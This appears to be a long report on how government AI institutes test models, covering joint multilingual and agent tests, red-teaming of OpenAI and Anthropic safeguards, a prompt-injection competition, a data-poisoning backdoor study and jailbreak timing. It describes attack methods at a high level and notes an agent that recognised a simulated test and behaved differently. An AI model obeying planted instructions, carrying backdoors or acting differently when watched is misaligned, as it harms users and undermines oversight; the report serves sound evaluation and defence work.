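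Participants give up some independence in return. They choose from projects that the red team has defined, such as automated tests of safeguards or ways to control an AI system that may be working against its operators. They can suggest their own ideas, but the team may reject those ideas. The team encourages them to publish "if appropriate", which gives them less freedom to publish than they would normally have at a university.

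The institute gets extra researchers and a chance to assess possible recruits before hiring them. Asa Cooper Stickland took part in MATS under a different mentor and now works at UK AISI, where he mentors others. Giorgi Giglemiani, whom MATS also lists as a mentor, did research at LASR Labs, another AI safety programme, before joining the institute. These two careers show that people can move from such programmes to the institute, but MATS gives no figures on where the stream's own participants went, so outsiders can't tell whether the fellowship mainly supplies government, companies or universities.

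Some people combine government and university work. Xander Davies leads the red team while studying for a PhD at Oxford under Yarin Gal, who also advises the team.

### American agreements

NIST's consortium of outside organisations, first named after the US AI Safety Institute, grew to more than 280 members. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and widened its purpose to include promoting the use of American AI. FedScoop described the change as part of a trend away from safety, which is fair to the new aims, but NIST also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

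Of the five other task groups, one writes early drafts of testing standards, one develops tools for assessing AI's risks and effects, one identifies gaps in the science of evaluation, and one produces templates for documenting data, models and tests. The fifth works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on problems that make language models unreliable for intelligence analysis, such as false statements and leaks of sensitive information.

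According to NIST's call for applicants, members contribute expertise, products, data or models. They sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract under which a federal laboratory can share staff and facilities but can't pay its partners. This arrangement suits a company that wants to influence future standards, but a university department without a grant may find it harder to spare staff.

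The conditions are also strict. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, a member must name everyone who helps with the work, even informally, and a new person can't start until NIST has signed an amendment. A professor who wanted a student's help for one summer could spend much of it waiting for the amendment. Members may describe their participation only in wording that NIST has approved, and they must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. It is unclear whether this applies to all their writing on AI or only to articles about the consortium. Either way, academics who want to criticise government policy have a reason not to join.

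NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume in earnest in August 2026. The consortium does not evaluate commercial products, so joining it does not let researchers take part in CAISI's tests of new models.

In March 2026 CAISI, as the American centre was then called, also signed an agreement with a single partner, OpenMined, a non-profit that makes free software for analysing data that its owner can't share. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two will study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test questions must remain confidential. For example, if a hospital can't release its patient records and a company won't hand over its model, software of this kind could run the test and give the researcher only the scores.

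This could eventually help academics study models that companies won't let them examine directly, and help testers keep their questions secret from developers. But the project is still research, and even if the software improves, companies would still have to agree to take part.

For work that requires state secrets, the American government can use the Energy Department's national laboratories, ten of which joined the TRAINS taskforce in 2024. They employ nuclear scientists with the security clearances that most university researchers lack, and have some of the world's most powerful computers. But because this work is secret, other scientists cannot check it as they can check the persuasion study.

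## Other national institutes and joint tests, 2024 to 2026

Most governments have no leading AI developer in their country and can't pay for a hundred technical staff. Those that want to test models have usually set up a small institute at an organisation that already employs researchers. Nine countries and the European Union also formed a group called the Network. Its members share methods and ran three joint tests between October 2024 and July 2025.

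### Small institutes in existing organisations

Singapore chose a university host, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* lists it among bodies that do the work of a safety institute under another name. Singapore also had Moonshot, a free testing program comparable to Britain's Inspect. Despite its small size, the country was one of the most active members, helping to lead all three joint tests.

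Japan's institute coordinates ministries and agencies, while other parts of the country's research system provide some of its contributions. For example, the second joint test used AnswerCarefully, a set of safety questions from Japan's National Institute of Informatics.

South Korea's institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state laboratory. In July 2026 the institute and ETRI organised the two-day Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security. The forum included practical red-teaming, and Microsoft and Google were among its partners.

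Canada divides its research between government scientists at the National Research Council and academics in a programme run by CIFAR, a research charity. In May 2024, France's national measurement laboratory, LNE, and its computer science institute, Inria, announced a joint programme to evaluate general-purpose models, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). INESIA, the French coordinating institute, came later. Australia drew on Data61, part of its national science agency, for the second joint test, according to the Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In May 2026, Australia's AI Safety Institute agreed to share research findings with UK AISI.

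The sums governments announced in 2024 were small. South Korea, through its institute, promised $1.8 million a year for four years for research on the risks of AI-generated content. Australia's science agency promised about $1.4 million a year for research on the same subject. Together these come to less than 4% of UK AISI's current yearly budget, though each covers one line of research rather than a whole institute.

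Germany and India have also set up institutes, but neither country belongs to the Network or took part in its joint tests. The Network has nonetheless tested models in Hindi and Telugu, two of India's main languages. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security in June 2026.

### How the Network began

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, governments agreed to cooperate on AI safety. Germany and Italy signed the summit's statement and looked like possible members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but in September the United States announced Kenya as the last founding member. Kenya was still the only African member in August 2025, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025). The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

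The group first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with US AISI as chair. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists the group's early work, including a joint statement on risk assessment and a research agenda on AI-generated content.

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. All four are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members might share results from their own tests, for example, but they did not promise to share access to models. They could hardly have done so, since companies had granted that access to individual governments.

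CSIS, a Washington research centre, expected economies of scale because ten institutes would no longer have to repeat the same research. It also warned that cooperation takes staff time, and that the few officials who understood AI safety already had to attend meetings of the G7, the United Nations and the OECD. It thought the United States would especially benefit, since the Network could influence practices that would mostly affect American companies.

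### The pilot test

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They chose easy public benchmarks because they wanted to compare their methods, not learn about the model. The benchmarks included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which models lose marks for inventing answers to questions that have none in the passage.

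| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score, out of 100) | Approach to SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| Britain | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

All three teams gave the model eight worked examples for GSM8K, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their first scores still differed by 6.5 points. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the teams exchanged code and logs and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's reply in different ways, and they had set different limits on the reply's length. The correction removed more than 60% of the errors in Singapore's first result.

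The model scored 9.4 points higher on SQuAD 2.0 for the American team than for the British team because the American team had done more elicitation. Neither score is wrong, but someone who saw only one could easily misjudge the model.

The American team also ran a general knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given it worked examples only in English, so the test may have overstated the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers to help design such tests.

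### Ten languages

The Network's second exercise tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) gave the first results that February, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the full report.

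The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), both available to download, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks, which try to get a model to break its rules, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Members produced more than 6,000 translations.

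Singapore ran the models in every language. A third model then labelled each response acceptable if it was relevant and would not help someone planning harm. People who knew the language labelled the same responses, and their labels took priority where they differed from the model's.

On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but the report does not identify which model got which score. Acceptability rates in most languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. Performance was weakest on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of them. Privacy was an exception to the usual pattern, with English scoring below the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

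The automatic judge was much less reliable in some languages than in others. Its ratings differed from human ratings on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, they differed on 5% or less. These errors are as large as the differences the institutes were trying to measure, so relying on the automatic scores alone could have created or hidden a gap between Japanese and English.

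The judge most often went wrong when a model began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this because of the warning, but the human marker rejected it because the detailed answer seemed to encourage the test.

Translation also changed what some prompts tested. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping to copy the poem would not infringe copyright there. The Canadian team used no jailbreaks, the hardest category, so its results are not directly comparable with those for most other languages.

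Some answers were too confused to mark as safe or unsafe. One model, asked in Telugu about a man in Yokohama, replied in a mixture of Telugu and English that an American actress lived in Reykjavik. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for such cases. Without this label, a model could look safe in a language only because it could barely produce coherent text in it.

Vij and colleagues based the results on a single run and had few markers for most languages. Repeat runs in English and Japanese gave similar totals, which is reassuring for those two languages.

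A smaller part of the exercise tested Mistral Large on hacking. Britain ran Cybench and a private French benchmark, and Japan and South Korea supplied translations. Unlike in the pilot, the members agreed on instructions for the model before they started, and they found that this made the results quicker to review. Their account describes the set-up but gives no scores.

### Agents in nine languages

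The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested models working as agents. All the members except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks in each of nine languages. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. The tools were simulated, so an agent could try to send money or an email without affecting anyone.

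The tasks were of three types, each with its own rule for passing. If the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, the agent had to refuse. If the request was harmless but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, the agent had to do the job and ignore the instruction. If a harmless request was unclear or risky to carry out, such as sending a document to one of two people with the same name, the agent had to find a safe way to do it or ask for clarification.

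A larger closed model passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. A smaller open model averaged 23%, with a range of about 14% to 35%. Both did far worse than the models in the chat test. A failed task does not necessarily mean that the agent did harm, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by not managing to use its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out.

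Scores were slightly higher in English overall, at about 40%, but only because the larger model did better in English. With 156 tasks and one run, a score near 46% has a standard error of about 4 points, so small differences between languages mean little.

Translating software caused problems that did not arise in the chat test. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent could not find that person, a failure unrelated to safety. Some agents also detected that the tools were not real. One created a false identity for an American social security application, then advised the user to treat such "simulations" responsibly. If an agent behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, the results are harder to apply to real use.

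Two models acted as judges, and people marked the same attempts. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the judges disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average. The judges were usually too lenient. In one case, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and both judges treated the request as harmless. In Mandarin, however, the judges were stricter than people.

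Members also changed parts of the test to see which affected the results. France simplified the judge's instructions, which had required it to identify each task's type even though the testers already knew it. South Korea varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models were generally safer, with one exception on fraud that may have come from a judge's mistakes.

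### What changed the hacking scores

Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the hacking tests on two open models, labelled E and F. They used the 40 exercises in Cybench and 79 easier ones in InterCode, with ten attempts at each. The table shows average success with the standard instructions and with two alternatives:

| Instructions | Model E, InterCode | Model F, InterCode | Model E, Cybench | Model F, Cybench |
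|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.5% | 56.5% | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Extra reasoning | 62.0% | 55.6% | 9.0% | Not given |
| Step-by-step reasoning with an example | 62.8% | 50.8% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

The agents did best with the standard instructions every time, but a statistical analysis with HiBayES, UK AISI's method, found no significant effect from changing them. Removing one tool also made no significant difference, since the agents usually found another way to run the same commands. In the pilot, by contrast, some small choices had mattered a great deal.

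Model E's average score on InterCode fell by 39% as testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15. It tried a wider range of actions, but they were less useful. Model F barely changed, perhaps because its other settings already limited the variety of its output. UK AISI's shorter summary swaps the two models, so the full report is worth checking before copying its settings.

Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E reached its limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but mostly by repeating itself. UK AISI warned that stronger models might make better use of a higher limit, and within a year it found in its own tests that they did.

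Faults in the test environment were a more serious problem, and the scores alone would have made them look like failures by the models. A search of the logs found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one exercise named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", so four of ten attempts failed. In another, the agents needed a file from the internet that the test system could not reach, and both models failed all ten times.

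Chance also had a large effect on the results. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode exercises on some attempts but not on others, and the same was true of Model E on 39. A single attempt at each exercise would have been a poor measure of which ones a model could solve. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so the second five added little.

### A new name and shared guidance

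In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* emphasised public trust and the adoption of AI, whereas the 2024 mission statement began with risks and how to reduce them. The American centre hosted the San Diego meeting that confirmed the change. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) listed the centre's aims in the group as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

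Two months later the members published eight points of agreement, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, and choose settings that suit that purpose. Testers should check for faults, report each test separately, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Results should include a measure of uncertainty and reflect realistic conditions, and non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. Testers should also consider different languages and cultures.

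These points are sensible but general. The harder problems are among the five open questions. Members had not settled whether every test should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, or what to do first when money is short. They were also unsure how much to publish about dangerous abilities, how strict a report template should be, and how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it.

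In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed its first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Several of its recommendations address problems seen in the joint tests. The guidance advises testers to try a few tasks before a full run, keep complete logs, and record which company's servers ran the model, because the same model can perform differently on different servers. It also advises them to compare an automatic judge's marks with those of human markers on a sample of answers.

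The guidance suggests using two to five tasks for early experiments, 70–80% of the tasks to improve the instructions, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. On a small test, that leaves few tasks for the final score. A quarter of Cybench's 40 exercises is only ten, and at a success rate of 50% the standard error would be about 16 percentage points. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that very large test sets can use a smaller share for tuning.

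The document is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It does not cover safeguard red-teaming, uplift studies, expert assessment, designing new tests or interpreting results, and it refers readers elsewhere for most questions about agents. A new institute could use it to run a benchmark properly, but not to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Members also published papers on three of the open questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's paper covers testing whole products. Canada's recommends being open about methods but keeping dangerous test questions and jailbreak details private. France's advises testers with little money to ask which results would change a decision, start with a quick test, and go further only if it finds something. The Network plans to write about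 agents next.

### Shared skills without shared models

Joint testing seems to have spread skills. Supporters argued in *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, that joint tests and staff exchanges would make every institute better informed. Kenya's record fits that claim, since by the third exercise its team was writing new fraud tasks and helping to analyse hacking logs. Singapore found and corrected a 6-point error because two other teams had run the same test. No single institute could easily have found native speakers to check thousands of prompts in ten languages.

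Eight of the ten members ran models in at least one exercise, but the published accounts describe Canada and Kenya only as preparing tasks, translating, marking and analysing results. Canada is a rich country, so a lack of money can't fully explain the difference. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) records who designed each test and who ran the models, because an institute that only marks answers depends on others to produce them.

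Access is a bigger limit. Both models in the multilingual test and the one in the pilot were free to download, and nothing in the agent reports suggests that members saw an unreleased model. Britain and the United States tested unreleased models together in 2024 through their own agreements with companies. In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) questioned whether the new cooperation would suffer if Britain backed away from requiring companies to provide models. The Network's members can become better at testing models that are already public, which helps a government choose software or prepare for misuse of an open model but gives it no early warning about a closed one.

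IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* proposed a tiered membership in which countries with established institutes would make the decisions and newer ones would get selected resources. Companies might trust a smaller group with sensitive results, but it would probably favour the institutes that already have the most access and leave out those that most need help.

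*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes further and calls the Network's coordination "increasingly nominal" after the United States withdrew from joint testing. That is too harsh, since the American centre hosted the December 2025 meeting, helped to write the guidance, and assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July 2026. But the criticism is fair about the Network's own tests. In November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no published joint exercise after the one on agents, so for 16 months newer institutes had guidance but no new shared test to practise on.

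## Red-teaming safeguards with companies and outside specialists, 2025 to 2026

The Network's joint tests used fixed sets of prompts and tasks so that other teams could repeat them. A red-teamer instead adapts each attempt to the model's last reply, as a real attacker would. Red-teaming can reveal weaknesses that a fixed test misses, but the results depend on who is attacking, how long they have and what they know about the system.

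### Public events, 2023 to 2026

The first large public red-teaming exercise took place in August 2023, before any government had an AI testing institute. At DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people spent two and a half days trying to make eight language models misbehave. The models came from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The American groups SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence organised the event, and the White House science office sponsored it.

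Participants chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or invent a law. The organisers' initial data, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, lists 17,469 conversations and 6,384 entries submitted for marking. Markers accepted 2,702 of these entries, or 42%, although the organisers' slides give the rate as 45%.

Some faults were much easier to find than others. ITPro Today reports success rates of 76% for bad arithmetic and 61% for false geography, but only 20% for getting a model to excuse human rights violations. One well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts. Ordinary questions with a false premise often worked better. When someone asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, a chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, though Qatar is not a significant producer. The same answer could mislead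 a user who sincerely believed the claim and wasn't attacking the model.

The DEF CON 31 red-teaming challenge could not show which company had the best safeguards. The organisers' final report, partly reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), says the data did not name the companies. Some companies had also supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. DEF CON's second red-teaming event, in 2024, paid more attention to process and rigour, which CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* called a step in the right direction.

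NIST tried public red-teaming in autumn 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join online, and 457 people enrolled. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the tasks as mild. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then invited some of the highest scorers to attack products from four developers at a security conference in Virginia. The online round was therefore also a cheap way to find talented people whom a government recruiter might never meet.

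About 40 researchers at the conference found 139 new ways around the safeguards in two days. The government never published the results, reportedly for political reasons, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Other developers therefore had no public report to help them check their own products for the same weaknesses.

Singapore recruited people for their knowledge of language and culture. In November and December 2024, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries in subjects such as linguistics and sociology. More than 300 other people took part online. The experts first chose the main kinds of prejudice to test for in each country, such as caste in India and physical appearance in South Korea. They then questioned four models in English and their own languages,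 acting as ordinary users rather than attackers.

The experts collected 1,335 biased answers in half a day, about 25 each, and 86% of these took only one prompt. Of the biased answers, 69% were in local languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* acknowledges that this may be partly because the experts were better at writing prompts in those languages. Its summary doesn't give the total number of prompts, so readers can't calculate how often the models gave biased answers.

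The 2026 challenge had more than 80 participants from 14 countries and tested whether simulated apps leaked confidential data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes one participant who needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the data from an app in English, but got it immediately from the same app in Khmer. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the Network's finding that safeguards were weaker in some languages. Japan's institute partnered in the event, and the French and South Korean institutes sent observers.

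### A continuing exchange with developers

Crowds are less suitable for testing defences against the most serious misuse, because a company will not explain its bioweapons filters to 2,000 outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic have shared such details with small government teams, and on 12 September 2025 both companies described their work with UK AISI and CAISI. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is only a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts, as does NIST (2025). Almost all the public detail therefore comes from the companies whose products the institutes were testing.

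UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which the institute attacked a prototype and privately reported what worked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tried again. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports.

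CAISI tested whether an outsider could take control of ChatGPT Agent and use it against its user. It found two previously unknown flaws that could, under certain conditions, have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws because other protections blocked the attempt. It then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A team of only cyber security specialists or only machine-learning specialists might have stopped at the first conclusion.

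Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that detect and block jailbreaks. The institutes tested them before and after Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) doesn't say which institute found each weakness. The two companies reported these repairs, among others:

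| Weakness | Found by | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that could give an attacker control of a ChatGPT Agent session | CAISI | OpenAI fixed them within one business day |
| Settings that let harmful material bypass OpenAI's filters | UK AISI | OpenAI changed the product's configuration |
| Universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring | UK AISI | OpenAI used them to measure and improve the monitoring |
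| Hidden instructions that misled Anthropic's early classifiers | Government testers | Anthropic patched the weakness |
| Harmful requests in disguised form | Government testers | Anthropic improved detection |
| A universal jailbreak that exposed a general design problem | Government testers | Anthropic redesigned its safeguards |

The redesign is probably the most valuable of these repairs because it can stop attacks that nobody has found yet, whereas blocking a single jailbreak stops only people who use that version. Testers also need to try the whole product. Faulty settings at OpenAI meant that harmful material never reached the filters, so a test of the filters alone would have missed the problem.

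By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found dozens of weaknesses with the two companies, according to Beaumont. In May 2026, it announced an agreement with Microsoft that also covers safeguard testing. But this work depends on companies providing their models. In September 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of UK testing before release, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported.

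### Which forms of access helped most

Both companies say deeper access made the testing more effective. They supplied unreleased prototypes of their safeguards, internal rules about forbidden content, and models that would not refuse harmful requests. Anthropic also shared a list of known weaknesses, which guided the testers' search.

Turning protections on and off helps testers because modern systems have several layers. Suppose a system has three independent layers and an average attack has a 5% chance of getting past each one. Only one attack in 8,000 will get past all three, so a tester who attacks the complete system will see thousands of failures and learn little from them. A tester who can attack each layer separately will succeed about once in 20 attempts, and can then try to combine the successful methods.

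Anthropic also let testers see the classifiers' scores as they worked. Testers can use a score to judge whether a change brought the attack closer to working, while an ordinary user learns only whether the system blocked a request. OpenAI similarly shared with UK AISI the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off the account bans that would have interrupted the work.

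Anthropic also found that long collaborations helped testers understand its systems and find more complex weaknesses, and it was in daily contact with them at critical stages. It also runs public bounty programmes, which bring in many varied reports from a large pool of people. Neither company measured how much each form of access helped, so their advice rests on experience.

This access also makes the results harder to apply to real attackers, who would not have the same help. Towards the end of the OpenAI work, UK AISI could develop a universal jailbreak only by using sophisticated techniques and after triggering many warnings. OpenAI concludes that it would probably have banned real attackers before they finished. That is plausible, but the testing could not confirm it because bans were turned off.

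### The Gray Swan agent competition

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition in which people attacked AI agents for a share of $171,800 in prizes. UK AISI sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, including some that companies had not yet released. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results.

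The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants had to make it reveal someone else's. In another, the agent sold insulin, which had a legal price limit, and participants had to make it charge ten times that limit. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated judges marked their attempts, and UK AISI experts could settle appeals.

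Participants caused more than 62,000 violations of the agents' rules. This is about 3% of all attempts, but the paper calculates its success rates per session. The rates depended heavily on whether the attacker spoke to the agent directly or planted instructions in material that it would read:

| Type of violation | Direct attacks | Planted instructions | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
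| Adopting a forbidden goal | 7.0% | Not given | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All four types together | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Planted instructions are especially worrying because the agent's user may be innocent. A company can ban a user who repeatedly attacks its agent, but that does not stop a stranger who has hidden instructions in a web page that another user asks the agent to read.

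Beaumont's review of 2025 describes the result as 62,000 vulnerabilities, but the paper counts successful violations, many of which may exploit the same weakness. A few attack templates worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes. The prizes came to less than $3 per successful violation, but they paid for far fewer than 62,000 separate discoveries.

The organisers selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. Models broke their rules in 20–60% of scenarios when given one attack per scenario, and most did so in nearly 100% when given ten. Because these attacks had already worked, a typical attacker starting from nothing would do worse, but someone who copied successful attacks from others might do just as well.

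More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. In UK AISI's analysis of the competition data, differences in scores on a science benchmark accounted for about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Developers therefore can't rely on greater capability alone to make the next model safer.

### Poisoned training data

Most red-teamers attack a finished model, but some attacks begin during training. Models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents that teach a model a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, which appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because testers don't know the trigger.

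Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to create a harmless backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

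The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1%, a share used in earlier research, would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

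The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made models comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study did not show that anyone could poison a commercial chatbot this way. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from early training would survive the safety training that companies do before release. Another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened with further training on clean text. Implanting more complex behaviour might also take more poisoned documents. The result is still useful to developers, because they can no longer assume that a larger training set will reduce the danger.

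Staff from all three organisations did the experiments. Javier Rando of Anthropic ran the main ones, and Alexandra Souly of UK AISI ran most of the smaller ones. Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of UK AISI did the early work that led to the hypothesis. The partnership let UK AISI study the training process, which it usually can't do when it tests a company's finished model.

### The time needed to break a safeguard

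UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards partly by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, the first took 10 minutes to break with an already public attack. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented this as a 40-fold improvement between model generations, but a comparison of two models can't establish a general trend.

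Other comparisons show how uneven protection is. The table combines the report's figures with approximate times from Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of UK AISI's red team:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
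| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' investment in protections such as separate classifiers and extra training. Companies have concentrated on biological misuse, where a success could be catastrophic, so a model can be hard to break on biology but easy on another subject. Dangerous biology requests may also be easier to block without annoying legitimate users than requests that have many harmless uses.

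Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the attackers' skill, prior knowledge and tools. A novice would probably need far longer than seven hours to develop the second attack, but if an expert published it, the next person might need only minutes. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A model that took seven hours to break in 2025 could therefore take less time now, even with the same safeguards.

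Models that anyone can download are much harder to protect, because users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any filters. Removing dangerous material from the training data may work better. In October 2026 UK AISI found this effective for biological models that work with proteins, but warned that the protection might not last if someone trained the model further.

### From an attack to a judgement about risk

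The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a rule against releasing any model that could be successfully attacked would have blocked them all. Officials and developers therefore need a way to decide how much a weakness matters. The institute describes evaluations as a key tool for deciding whether protections are sufficient for a particular system and use.

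In February 2025 the institute proposed core principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, and in May it published an example safety case for such safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. It must connect each piece of evidence to a claim about harm, so a red team's result is one step in the argument rather than its conclusion.

Suppose a company wants to argue that its chatbot will give very few people useful help with a biological weapon. Security officials estimate that 200 people a year would seriously seek such help. From its tests, the red team estimates that one in ten of them could develop a jailbreak, and the company expects account bans to stop four-fifths of those who do. On these assumptions, four people a year would get useful help.

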